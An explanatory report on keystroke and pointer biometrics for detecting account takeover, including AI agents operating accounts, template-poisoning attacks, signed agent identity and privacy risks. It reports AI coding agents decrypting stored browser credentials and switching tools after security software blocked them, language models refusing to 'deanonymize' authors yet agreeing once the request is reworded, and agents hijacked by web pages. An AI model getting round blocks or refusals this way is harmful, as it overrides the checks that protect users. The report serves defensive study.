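A site could apply the test to blocks of keystrokes within a session instead of to whole sessions. This would speed up detection during a long email, but a bank transfer may involve too few keystrokes to fill a block. The site could also start S at 2.5 instead of zero after a risky event, such as a password reset. The test then detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 6.4 sessions and a shift of four in about 1.2. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 sessions to 430.

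The test also works badly when the thief and the owner take turns using the account. Each normal session lowers S by about 0.5 until it reaches zero, so in the example about seven sessions by the owner cancel out one by the thief. If the owner signs in daily and the thief every couple of weeks, each of the thief's sessions is nearly as hard to detect as the first.

After an alarm, the site can estimate when the change began by finding when S was last at zero, then check whether the owner got a new computer around that time. The estimate can be well off. In the textbook's example, the average shifted at the eighth measurement and the alarm came at the twelfth, but S had been above zero since the second. The alarm also doesn't show who caused the change, since Ayotte and colleagues' volunteers could have set it off just by practising.

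### Updating without learning the intruder

A site can respond to drift by updating the owner's profile. A moving window adds each new sample and drops the oldest, while a growing window keeps them all. When Ayotte and colleagues updated each profile after every session, the error rate stopped rising, but they added only the owner's samples. A real site has to use the existing profile to decide whether a session belongs to the owner before learning from it.

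A profile has to update as the owner changes, or it will eventually flag the owner, but updating it freely can make it adapt to an intruder. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi measured this trade-off on the ".tie5Roanl" recordings in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (2013). They mixed impostors' samples with the owner's and let the system add only samples that matched the profile closely enough.

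| Rule for adding a sample | Impostors' samples added | Owner's samples left out |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Under 10% | Under 26% |
| Strict | Under 0.1% | Over 84% |

The permissive rule's figure for impostors applies when they supplied 30% to 50% of the samples. In that range, the permissive rule gave far lower error rates than not updating the profile, while the strict rule gave only slightly lower ones. The strict rule tends to leave out samples that differ from the profile, which are the ones needed to update it as the owner changes.

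Takeovers make up far less than 30% of sessions, so most profiles would pick up fewer impostor samples than this. However, a thief who keeps using one account may produce most of its sessions for a week.

An intruder can also change a profile on purpose. Giot and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with artificial typing that at first resembled the owner's and then gradually became more like someone else's. Equal error rates rose from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%. The system was vulnerable because it learned from every sample it accepted.

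Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, attacked face recognition systems that update the owner's profile over time. They created a series of faces between the owner's and the attacker's, so that each update brought the profile a little closer to the attacker. When the attacker knew which neural network the system used, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in about 15%. The system kept accepting the owner, so the owner had no reason to suspect anything. Typing may be easier to adjust in small steps than a face, especially for an agent whose software sets the exact timing of each key.

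One remedy is to ask for proof of identity before updating the owner's profile. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, required a PIN or password before it updated a face profile. This interrupts the owner, and it fails if the thief has the PIN or password. Apple's Face ID could also learn from a face it had just rejected if the user promptly entered the correct passcode. That is sensible when the owner has grown a beard, but a similar rule on a website would let a thief with a stolen password add their own typing to the owner's profile. The proof should come from something the thief is less likely to have, such as the owner's phone.

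A site can also wait a couple of weeks before adding new sessions to the profile, which gives the owner time to report a theft before the thief's sessions become part of it. But the profile is then always out of date. In the password study, the network's equal error rate was 20.0% with a two-week-old profile and 14.6% with a fresh one.

A third approach is to keep more than one profile per person. In their 2012 experiments, Giot and colleagues got the best compromise by combining a moving window with a growing one and averaging the two scores. They also paired a growing window with a fixed profile. When a sample had to match only one of that pair, the system learned more impostor samples than with any other method. A fixed profile is still useful as a record, because many small updates add up to a large distance from it. The site can investigate that distance without letting the fixed profile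 approve sessions.

Lovisotto and colleagues suggest checking whether successive updates all move the profile in the same direction, as their attack does. In face recognition, this check had an equal error rate of 7% to 14% and detected over 99% of attacks after two samples. It might raise more false alarms for typing, since practice also changes an owner's typing steadily in one direction.

Other methods change which samples are used to update the profile. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Behavior Aging from Keystroke Dynamics*, try to update it only for permanent changes, so that typing while tired one evening doesn't alter it. Waiting to see whether a change is permanent delays the update. Pisani, Giot and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced template update*, also learn from samples that the system attributes to impostors, which improved accuracy in some of their tests.

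Published results for all these methods depend on how researchers average the errors. Suppose an updating system has error rates of 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% in four successive sessions. The running averages are 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%, so the rise looks half as steep. A single average of 16% doesn't show the rise at all. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) showed with real typing scores that such choices can make the same system look poor or fairly good.

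### An owner who starts using an agent

When an owner begins to delegate some tasks, the account has two legitimate patterns of use. The operator changes abruptly in the first delegated session, so its typing and pointer data may look just like a takeover. Adding that session to the owner's profile creates a different problem.

Suppose the owner with an average latency of 140 ms lets the Browser Use agent handle 30% of sessions. The agent's latency is about 15 ms and hardly varies. A single profile of all the sessions would have an average of about 103 ms and a standard deviation of about 64 ms. The owner would be 0.6 standard deviations from this average and the agent 1.4. A thief averaging 100 ms would fit the profile almost perfectly, although neither the owner nor the agent types at that speed.

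A site can keep separate profiles for the owner and the owner's AI agent. It first judges whether a person or a machine is operating the account, then compares the session with the matching profile. This keeps the agent's sessions from distorting the owner's profile and avoids an alarm every time the agent pays a bill for the owner. Writing profiles need the same separation, because the agent's emails would otherwise distort the record of the owner's style.

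The agent's profile protects the account less than the owner's profile does, because a thief using the same agent product would match it too. A site that adds an agent profile needs other evidence before trusting a match, such as a device the owner has registered. It could also limit what delegated sessions can do, for example by allowing payments only to existing payees. This makes the agent less useful to an owner who wants it to pay someone new, such as a plumber.

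Creating the agent profile is risky too, because a thief could enrol their own agent. If the site starts a new profile for every unfamiliar pattern without checking, it will soon create one for the thief. It has to ask the owner, through a channel the thief doesn't control, whether the new agent is theirs.

A session can also contain both the owner's and the agent's patterns. The owner may type the password, let the agent fill in a form and then approve the payment personally. An average over the whole session would fit neither profile, so the site has to divide the session wherever control seems to change. Some of the pieces may be only a few keystrokes long.

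Agents also change abruptly when their makers update them. A site with many customers can often recognise an update because every copy of the agent starts typing differently at about the same time. If only one customer's agent changes, the site has more reason to investigate.

The owner's profile may become outdated if an agent does almost everything and the owner types on the site only a few times a year. If a thief then signs in and works by hand, the site has only that old profile to compare with the thief's typing.

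## Error rates in use: rare takeovers, combined signals and imitation

Researchers often test a detector on similar numbers of intruders and owners. At a real bank, perhaps one session in 100,000 is a takeover, so even if a detector does well in a balanced test, almost all of its alarms can be false.

### 95 real alerts among 100,000 false ones

Suppose a bank has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are takeovers. Its detector flags 95% of takeovers and 1% of legitimate sessions.

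| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate sessions | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one alert in 1,050 is for a real takeover. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 8,000 hours to review them all.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five real alerts, so the bank has much more to gain from reducing false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. To verify that rate with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 315,000 legitimate sessions without a false alarm, whereas FP-Agent's test set had about 109 human sessions.

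False-alarm rates can be higher than the 1% assumed here. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested rules that detect contradictions in a visitor's browser details, using a page whose address the researchers had given only to students. The rules wrongly flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests, probably because some students were experimenting with tools that disguise the browser. At that rate, the bank would have more than 300,000 false alarms. Typing and pointer detectors use different evidence, so their rate could be higher or lower. They may do worse on a bank's pages than in the lab, as FP-Agent did on unfamiliar tasks.

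Sessions that owners delegate to AI agents add to the false alarms. If 2% of 10 million sessions are delegated, a detector that recognises machines perfectly will flag 200,000 permitted sessions. Even if agents carry out all 100 takeovers, and the detector therefore flags every one, only one in 2,001 flagged sessions is a takeover.

In this example, the detector recognises a machine in 100% of takeovers and 2% of legitimate sessions, so detecting a machine has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of takeover. If customers delegate 20% of legitimate sessions to agents, the ratio falls to 5. Even perfect machine detection therefore becomes weaker evidence of takeover as more customers use agents.

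### Adding up the evidence

A bank can do better by combining signals. It starts with the odds of takeover before looking at the session, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(starting odds) + log(typing ratio) + log(style ratio)

Suppose a session's typing has a ratio of 1,000 in favour of an intruder, and the style of a message sent in the session has a ratio of 30.

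| Evidence | Odds or ratio | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 100,000 | −5.00 |
| Typing | 1,000 | +3.00 |
| Writing style | 30 | +1.48 |
| New odds | 3 to 10 | −0.52 |

Odds of 3 to 10 mean a takeover probability of 3/13, or about 23%. Either signal alone would have left that probability at 1% or less. Even with two strong signals of a takeover, the operator is still probably the owner.

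Evidence in the owner's favour has a ratio below 1, so its logarithm is negative. If 5% of takeovers and 90% of legitimate sessions come from a device the owner has registered, seeing that device multiplies the odds of takeover by about 0.056 and lowers the probability from 23% to under 2%. A missing signal adds zero, as when the owner dictates a message and there is no typing to measure.

The ratio of 1,000 is generous. Type2Branch, the most accurate typing network described earlier, could flag 90% of impostors' samples and about 0.5% of owners' samples, so an average flag from it has a ratio of about 180. That lowers the probability from 23% to about 5%. The system that Dibya and colleagues tested on less controlled typing flagged 95% of impostors' samples and about 16% of owners' samples. Its ratio is only 6, and the probability falls to about 0.2%. An extreme score can be stronger evidence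 than an average flag, but to estimate how much stronger, the bank needs enough data to know how often its real customers produce such scores.

The style ratio also depends on how the owner writes their emails. It can fall from 20 to about 4 if the owner has a chatbot write a quarter of them, as in the example in the section on machine-written text.

### Counting the automation layer once

Adding logarithms works only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the session is a takeover, knowing one signal doesn't help us predict the other. An AI agent's typing and pointer movements badly violate this condition because the same automation layer produces both.

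Suppose every agent types impossibly fast and makes its pointer jump, and people do neither. Suppose also that agents carry out all takeovers and 2% of legitimate sessions. Fast typing then occurs in 100% of takeovers and 2% of legitimate sessions, a likelihood ratio of 50. A jumping pointer has the same ratio. Because the two signals always occur together, their combined ratio is also 50, not the 2,500 that multiplying the two ratios would give.

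| Evidence counted | Ratio used | Apparent chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and pointer together, counted once | 50 | 0.05% |
| Typing and pointer, counted separately | 2,500 | 2.4% |
| Typing, pointer and scrolling, counted separately | 125,000 | 56% |

In the last row, the bank would conclude that a customer's bill-paying agent was more likely than not a thief, even though it had learned only that it was an agent. The bank can avoid this by using real sessions to estimate one ratio for the whole combination of signals. If the bank already knows that an agent is operating the account, chatbot-like writing adds hardly any evidence of takeover.

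Signals from people overlap too, though less completely. A new laptop or a sprained wrist changes a person's typing and pointer movement on the same day.

### The office experiments

*Decision Fusion for Multimodal Active Authentication* (2013), by Fridman, Stolerman and colleagues, combined typing, pointer movement and writing style. The researchers hired temporary workers to read, write and browse in an office for a week each, and recorded about 1.2 million keystroke events and 10 million mouse movements from 19 people. Their system had ten detectors, which they called sensors: three for the mouse, two for typing, four for writing style and one for how often a person visited 20 popular websites.

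| Sensors used | Intruders accepted | Owners rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Without web browsing | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| Without writing style | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Without either | 1.02% | 1.02% |

Removing writing style from the combined signals let in about six times as many intruders. However, the style sensors used 10 or 30 minutes of writing, much more than a thief needs to write to request a payment.

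In *Multi-modal decision fusion for continuous authentication*, Fridman, Stolerman and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 67 people. Each was meant to spend six hours a day writing blog posts and two summarising articles, but many spent a lot of that time on Facebook and other sites. Everyone used an identical laptop and mouse, so the system couldn't recognise people by their equipment.

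Each sensor classified the user as the owner or an intruder, and the system weighted each result by how often that sensor had been wrong. For example, a sensor that rejects 10% of owners and accepts 5% of intruders is 18 times (90/5) as likely to accept an owner as an intruder, and 9.5 times (95/10) as likely to reject an intruder as an owner. The system combined the results by adding the logarithms of the ratios that favoured the owner and subtracting those that favoured an intruder.

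With two typing sensors and nine mouse sensors, the system accepted 0.4% of intruders and rejected 1% of owners after 30 seconds. After five minutes, the rates were below 0.1% and 0.2%. Writing style added almost nothing over one or two minutes and helped considerably only after 10 to 30 minutes. The most useful sensors measured small curves in the mouse's path, key hold times and the gaps between keystrokes. They weren't always the most accurate, but they produced data most often.

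These error rates are much lower than those the typing studies found for everyday use, partly because the test was easier. The intruders were other workers in the experiment, and the system had trained on their behaviour too. It was also built on the assumption that an intruder was as likely as the owner to be at the keyboard. At the imaginary bank, rejecting 0.2% of owners would still cause about 20,000 false alarms for 100 takeovers, even if the system made only one decision per session.

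The voting rule also assumes that the sensors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely when three of them measure the speed, angle and straightness of the same movement. The measured error rates are still valid because they come from real recordings, but a bank shouldn't treat the total as the probability of takeover.

An intruder who sits down mid-session is harder to catch because the system at first analyzes a mixture of both people's behavior. With a 100-second window, the system took about 200 seconds to respond fully.

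Later studies also found that combining signals helps. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Cheating Ring Detection* (2024) compared pairs of sessions from about 127,000 people who took an online English test, to find one person sitting the test under several names. A network that used typing and mouse movement did slightly better than one that used typing alone. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) combined text, app use, web browsing and location from 200 people's phones. The equal error rate was 5% after one minute and 1% after 30 minutes, and location contributed most. Location is good evidence against someone who has stolen a phone, but it wouldn't expose a hijacked agent running on the owner's device.

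### Imitated input

In November 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues got published detectors to accept machine input as human, although the timing between actions still differed from people's.

A bank that allows for imitation has to give less weight to its detector's results. Suppose agents carry out 60 of every 100 takeovers, people carry out the other 40, and half of the agents pass as human. Then 70% of takeovers look human, compared with 98% of legitimate sessions, so looking human lowers a session's odds of being a takeover by less than a third. The detector flags the other 30% of takeovers and 2% of legitimate sessions, so the likelihood ratio for a flag falls from 50 to 15.

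An intruder whose input looks human must also match the owner's typing rhythm to pass an owner check. A stolen mailbox contains samples of the owner's writing, which a language model can sometimes imitate, but no record of how the owner types. A typing profile may therefore still detect an intruder that a general test for machines has missed, though only with the error rates described earlier.

Fridman and colleagues tested how much successful imitation their system could withstand by feeding some sensors the owner's real data while an intruder used the computer, starting with the most useful sensors. The system tolerated three spoofed sensors out of 11, but accuracy fell sharply from the fourth. However, all 11 sensors depended on the same keyboard and mouse, so an intruder who imitates the owner's pointer movement convincingly may spoof all nine mouse sensors at once.

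Some researchers are looking for signals that are harder to fake. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) adds finger pressure and hand movement to typing rhythm, citing earlier work in which software learned to imitate typing rhythm. The method requires a special glove, so it is of little use to an ordinary website.

### Who gets the false alarms

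Some customers get more false alarms than others. Suppose 1% of the bank's sessions come from people with a tremor, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those but only 0.8% of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 1%, so the bank's usual report would not show the higher rate for people with a tremor.

Those percentages are invented, because none of the studies in this section measured false-alarm rates for disabled users. There is still good reason to expect their rates to differ from other users'. *Keystroke Biometrics as a Tool for the Early Diagnosis and Clinical Assessment* reviews the use of typing rhythm to detect Parkinson's disease, which often causes tremor and slow movement. If the disease changes typing enough to help with diagnosis, it can presumably also make an account's owner fail a check against an old typing profile.

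In *Accessible authentication*, Furnell, Helkala and Woods compared sign-in methods against ten kinds of impairment. They judged that typing recognition could cause usability problems for six of the ten, including impaired vision, memory and dexterity, and that fingerprint recognition could do so for three. These are expert judgments, not experimental results, and they don't indicate how severe the problems would be.

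People who use only a keyboard are at particular risk of failing tests meant to detect machines, because they leave no pointer path. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, published by the web standards body W3C, reports that an older version of Google's "I'm not a robot" checkbox often responded to keyboard navigation by showing a traditional puzzle. Many users of assistive technology can't solve these puzzles. Some sites no longer offered the audio alternative and instead told users that their computer might be sending automated queries. W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly went well, so the problem didn't affect everyone.

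It seems better for a bank to measure false alarms separately with disabled volunteers and let every customer appeal without giving an explanation, rather than exempt people who use assistive software. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of sign-in with screen readers, confirmed that a website can detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension. But detecting such software to grant an exemption would reveal a disability that the customer may not want to disclose, and a thief's agent could claim the same exemption.

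Account owners who use AI agents also set off false alarms. The security company Sophos found a similar problem on Windows computers, where its software blocks behaviour typical of attackers. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of blocks triggered by AI coding agents in June 2026. Counted by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the blocks were for accessing stored credentials and 28.8% were for running suspicious commands.

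Much of this activity appeared harmless. In one case, an agent decrypted the browser's stored credentials, almost certainly to automate a browsing session. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from the official Python website. When Sophos's software blocked the download, Codex tried a different tool, and the software blocked that too. Human attackers also switch tools when one fails, which used to help distinguish them from simple scripts.

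Some of these actions are risky whoever performs them, so Sophos doesn't conclude that its rules should ignore agents. It gives no false-alarm rate because it counted only what the rules caught. The data also come from programs running on a computer, not from sessions in a web account.

### Checking, delaying or blocking

An alert with a one-in-1,050 chance of being right can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Many sites already use risk-based authentication, which asks for extra proof of identity when features such as the device or location make a login look risky (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020, *Is This Really You?*). The US standards agency NIST recommends this approach. A site could add typing and pointer evidence to its risk score.

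The table applies three responses to the bank's original detector, with its 99,999 false alarms. Its figures are based on a loss of $2,000 per takeover and a response that always prevents that loss, so stopping 95 takeovers would save $190,000.

| Response | Assumed cost to a wrongly flagged owner | Total cost of false alarms | Worthwhile if the chance of takeover is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra login check | $0.50 | $50,000 | 1 in 4,001 |
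| Delayed payment | $5 | $500,000 | 1 in 401 |
| Blocked account | $100 | $10 million | 1 in 21 |

The extra check is the only response that saves more than it costs. Even if thieves got past half of the checks, it would save $95,000 and cost $50,000. The session with unusual typing and style has a 23% chance of being a takeover, which would justify any of the three responses. But blocking it would lock out a genuine owner about three times in four, so the bank should try the cheaper responses first.

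A site can test a threshold on old data before adopting it. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) did this for a large online service. The researchers set the threshold to block a chosen share of attackers, then replayed every legitimate login in order, using only the data the service had at the time of each one. This shows how many extra checks real users would have faced.

The cost averages 50 cents but differs greatly between users. Furnell and colleagues describe a bank that makes customers generate a code in a phone app and enter it on the website within 30 seconds, which is hard for someone with limited dexterity. W3C points out that voice calls exclude many deaf users and that text messages exclude people without an accessible device for reading them. Facial checks have similar problems. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems*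 reports on a study warning that stricter identity checks could exclude blind people from government services. If the people most likely to get a false alarm are also the least able to pass the extra check, it can effectively block them. Offering several verification methods would help.

The check must also reach the owner. An agent that can read the owner's email may be able to enter a code sent there without the owner knowing. If a web page has hijacked the agent, the question "Is this you?" won't help, because the owner did start the session. A message on the owner's phone such as "Pay $900 to J. Smith?" is better, because the owner can then approve or reject the payment itself.

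A delay gives the owner time to notice a strange payment and cancel it, provided the bank sends an alert somewhere the thief can't delete it. A delay also inconveniences an owner's agent much less than a block does. But it can't protect private mail, because a thief needs only a moment to read a message.

### Signed agent identity

Some false alarms would disappear if agents could prove which product they were. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets them do this with cryptographic signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a September draft by Meunier and Major (2026), describes how it works. The company behind an agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. An impostor can copy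 the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

The main weakness of having agents sign their requests is that signing is voluntary. A thief's agent can omit the signature and pose as an ordinary browser, so the bank still needs a way to detect unsigned agents. Wang and colleagues consider voluntary systems ineffective for this reason. Such systems are ineffective for catching thieves, but signatures could still spare many honest customers a false alarm.

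*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a site could check, and six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

Agents may have had good reason not to give their names. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 10,000 popular websites with software that was identical except for the name it gave. When the name was ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it, compared with 0.5% when the name was Firefox. An agent that gives its real name but can't prove its identity is therefore more likely to be refused than one that pretends to be a browser.

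Chen and colleagues requested pages through a genuine Claude service that sites could verify by its network address. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an unverified copy using the same name. The service didn't use a Web Bot Auth signature, but the result suggests that agent companies would benefit from signing. The study left out login pages, so banks may treat agents differently.

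Meunier and Major state that a valid signature still doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. A thief who gives a stolen password to a signed consumer agent gets the same valid signature as the account's owner would. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved either.

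The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the contents of the request, so anyone who obtains a signed request could reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the contents, and a bank would be wise to require both before accepting a payment.

Signatures are useful partly because behaviour can't reliably identify an individual agent. Several experiments described earlier recognised agent products from their behaviour, but not whose copy was running. *AI Identity* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that behaviour can't serve as an identity signal at all, on the grounds that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same prompt.

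*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that signing could lead to a two-tier web, where sites welcome identified agents and restrict anonymous ones. A bank might then restrict people whose typing or pointer movement looks automated, and they would have no signature to offer because they aren't agents.

An agent needs something from the owner as well as from its maker to show that it has permission. A bank could let the owner approve a particular agent on a registered phone and then give that agent its own credential, limited to certain actions and amounts. A thief who had only the password couldn't get an agent approved this way. A web page could still hijack the approved agent, but the limits would reduce how much the hijacker could take.

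## Privacy costs of collecting the signals

A bank can detect a change in a customer's typing only if it has been recording how that customer types. Because takeovers are rare, nearly all of the recordings come from legitimate customers, and the recordings can reveal a good deal more than who is typing.

### What a site records

| Signal | What the site records | What else it may show |
|---|---|---|
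| Typing | When each key goes down and up, often with a code for the key | The text itself, including words the customer deleted before sending |
| Pointer | Positions, up to about 60 a second, plus clicks and scrolls | What the customer looked at or hesitated over; a tremor |
| Writing style | Messages, or word and character counts taken from them | Who wrote an anonymous text somewhere else |
| Activity | Times of sign-ins and posts, pages opened, people written to | Sleep, working hours, friendships |

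Phones can record much more than typing. Subash and colleagues describe HuMIdb, a research dataset for which 600 people typed, swiped and drew shapes in the air. It includes their touches and data from the phones' motion and light sensors, GPS, WiFi, Bluetooth and microphones. A bank needs very little of this to check someone's typing.

BioCatch, which sells behavioural monitoring to banks, says it collects over 3,000 behavioural signals and analyses 18 billion sessions a month on more than 680 million accounts. That is about 26 sessions per account each month, or nearly one a day. BioCatch tells banks that the monitoring runs "invisibly in the background" and presents this as an advantage for the customer.

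### What typing and pointer data reveal

A typing profile that identifies an account's owner on one site could also identify them on another. The ICO (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this risk "linkage".

With a threshold that rejected 99.9% of impostors, the Type2Branch network still recognised 56% of genuine typing samples. If a data broker used it at that threshold to search a million accounts for the person behind one typing profile, about 1,000 strangers would match, and the right account would match just over half the time. Typing alone therefore can't pick one person out of a million. But if the broker already knew that the account belonged to one of 50 people, the chance of any stranger matching would be only about 5%, so a match would be fairly convincing.

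Typing data can also reveal what someone typed. If the site stores a code for each key, as TypeNet requires, it has the text, including any passwords. Timing alone reveals less, but it still gives some information, because two keys on opposite hands usually follow each other faster than two keys under the same finger. SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, encrypts each key press but sends it immediately, so an eavesdropper can see when it happened. In 2001 Dawn Song, David Wagner and Xuqing Tian estimated that these timings made guessing a password typed over SSH about 50 times faster.

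In *On the Inference of Soft Biometrics from Typing Patterns*, Udandarao, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) tried to infer people's age and sex from how they typed. They used recordings of 117 people who had copied sentences and answered questions on a desktop, a tablet and a phone, trained their models on 70% of them and tested on the rest. Their best models identified sex correctly 93% of the time and estimated age with an average error of 1.77 years.

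The age result is less impressive than it sounds because everyone in the study was between 19 and 35, so guessing the average age for everybody would be off by only about 2.5 years. The 93% is probably too high, since it is the best result from many combinations of model, device and kind of text, and the test group had only about 35 people. Udandarao and colleagues cite another study that predicted sex from 15 minutes of chat with 72% accuracy, even though it used writing style as well as typing.

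*Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016) cites higher figures, between 80% and 100% for age, sex and handedness. It also points out that these inferences don't require a stored profile of the person. An attacker can train a model on other people's typing and apply it to a stranger's.

The evidence that typing and mouse use reveal emotion is mixed. Subash and colleagues describe an experiment by Epp and colleagues in which a program recorded people's everyday typing and regularly asked them how they felt. The resulting models could detect states such as nervousness, sadness and tiredness with 77% to 88% accuracy. But *Tracking stress via the computer mouse* reports no clear relationship between stress and mouse use in an online experiment with four tasks, such as dragging objects and adjusting sliders. The high-stress group felt only slightly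 more stressed than the low-stress group, so the experiment may have missed an effect of severe stress.

The evidence on Parkinson's disease is much better. Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, combined the results of earlier studies. On average, typing tests detected 86% of people with Parkinson's and cleared 83% of people without it, though results varied widely between studies. One of the best results comes from *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement*, which tested 103 people, 32 of them with mild Parkinson's. The method detected at least 92% of the early cases from fewer than 400 words of typing.

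Tests like these tend to do worse outside the clinic. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* cites a method based on hold times that had an AUC of 0.83 for typing in a clinic and 0.76 for typing at home or elsewhere.

If someone used such a test on a bank's customers, most of the positive results would be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 customers have Parkinson's. At the average accuracy above, the test would flag 86 of them and 1,683 others, so about 95% of the people flagged wouldn't have the disease. The people wrongly flagged could still be harmed if an insurer got the list.

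The data can also be collected without a medical study. White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018), in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, looked for Parkinson's in 18 months of ordinary Bing search logs. The logs covered about 31 million people who had searched for possible symptoms, 703 of whom had also typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons". The classifier's inputs included repeated searches and small back-and-forth pointer movements. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of the other users, it found 34.6% of the 703.

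That works out at about 243 people correctly flagged and 31,000 apparently flagged in error. Some of the 31,000 may have had the disease without mentioning it in a search, but White and colleagues had no medical records to check. Still, Microsoft collected these logs to improve its search results, and the people in them were looking something up, not seeking a medical examination.

### Unmasking the author of an anonymous text

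The method used to check whether an employee wrote a suspicious email can also help identify who wrote an anonymous letter. Suppose a company keeps style profiles of its 5,000 employees to detect hijacked email accounts, and a newspaper prints an anonymous letter about the company's safety record. If the detector wrongly matches 1% of people, comparing the letter with every profile will produce about 50 wrong names and quite possibly the right one. A match wouldn't prove that someone wrote the letter, but the company could question about 50 people instead of 5,000.

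*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested something similar on journalists. The system measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary in two texts, then has a language model use the measurements to estimate how likely it is that the same person wrote both. It had to pick out one journalist's articles from a set in which half were by other people. The F1 score was 0.67 with ten earlier articles by the journalist to compare against, and 0.83 with 500.

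The system did much worse without a particular suspect. When it chose from everyone in its database, its first three guesses included an article's true author only 16% of the time. A list of 20 candidates included the true author for 78% of articles when the names came from the database, but for only 1.2% when they came from a web search. A mail provider that stores style profiles is building this kind of database.

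Language models can also identify anonymous writers from what they write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the discussion site Hacker News. They took 987 people who had publicly linked their two accounts, removed the names and links from the Hacker News accounts, and mixed these with about 89,000 others. Language models summarised what each user had revealed about their life and work, searched for similar summaries and judged the best candidates. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. An older method that compared attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

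The 45% is probably too high for people who are trying to hide, because it comes from people who linked their accounts publicly. However, the attack is cheap. In a separate test, an AI agent with web search identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users for $1 to $4 each, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong.

Desai and colleagues gave the model even less, only one text and no web access. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. When it was given the conference's published list of reviewers, it identified 76% in a sample of 2,000. It also identified the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

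Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Frontier models are therefore mainly a threat to people who write a lot in public. Style profiles made from private email would extend that threat to people who have never published anything.

Model refusals offer little protection. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused most often, but still declined under 2% of requests. Zhang and Zhang found that a model would usually refuse to "deanonymize" an article's author but agree to compare the article's style with that of known writers.

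Rewriting the text does more to hide who wrote it. In Zhang and Zhang's test, asking a model to paraphrase an article lowered the F1 score for a single suspect from 0.83 to 0.76. Telling the model which features had identified the author lowered the score to 0.56, close to guessing. But a whistleblower would have to know to do this before sending the letter.

### When the law treats behaviour as biometric data

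The first of European law's two separate tests is whether data meet the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) of the GDPR. Biometric data are personal data that come from specific technical processing, relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The UK has kept this definition in the chapter *General provisions* (2022) of its own version of the GDPR.

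How someone types clearly fits the legal definition of biometric data, and the ICO lists keystroke recognition as an example. Pointer movement probably fits too, since the ICO explains "behavioural" in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills. Writing style is harder to classify because it is a kind of behaviour, but choosing "however" over "but" isn't a motor skill. In an earlier report on biometric technologies, the ICO warned that some new forms of behavioural analysis may fall outside the definition even though researchers call them biometrics.

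The second test is the purpose of the processing. Article 9 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies. Checking whether the user is the account's owner has this purpose. According to the ICO, the stricter rules apply as soon as the site collects the data, even if it never finds a match or deletes everything within a fraction of a second.

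The exceptions include explicit consent and substantial public interest, but the public interest exception must be based on a specific law. There is no general exception for security or a company's legitimate interests, though UK law has an exception for preventing or detecting unlawful acts when asking for consent would defeat the purpose.

If a bank relies on explicit consent for a typing check, customers have the right to withdraw it, so a thief who controls an account could turn off the check in its settings. To prevent this, the bank would have to ask for other proof of identity before accepting the change.

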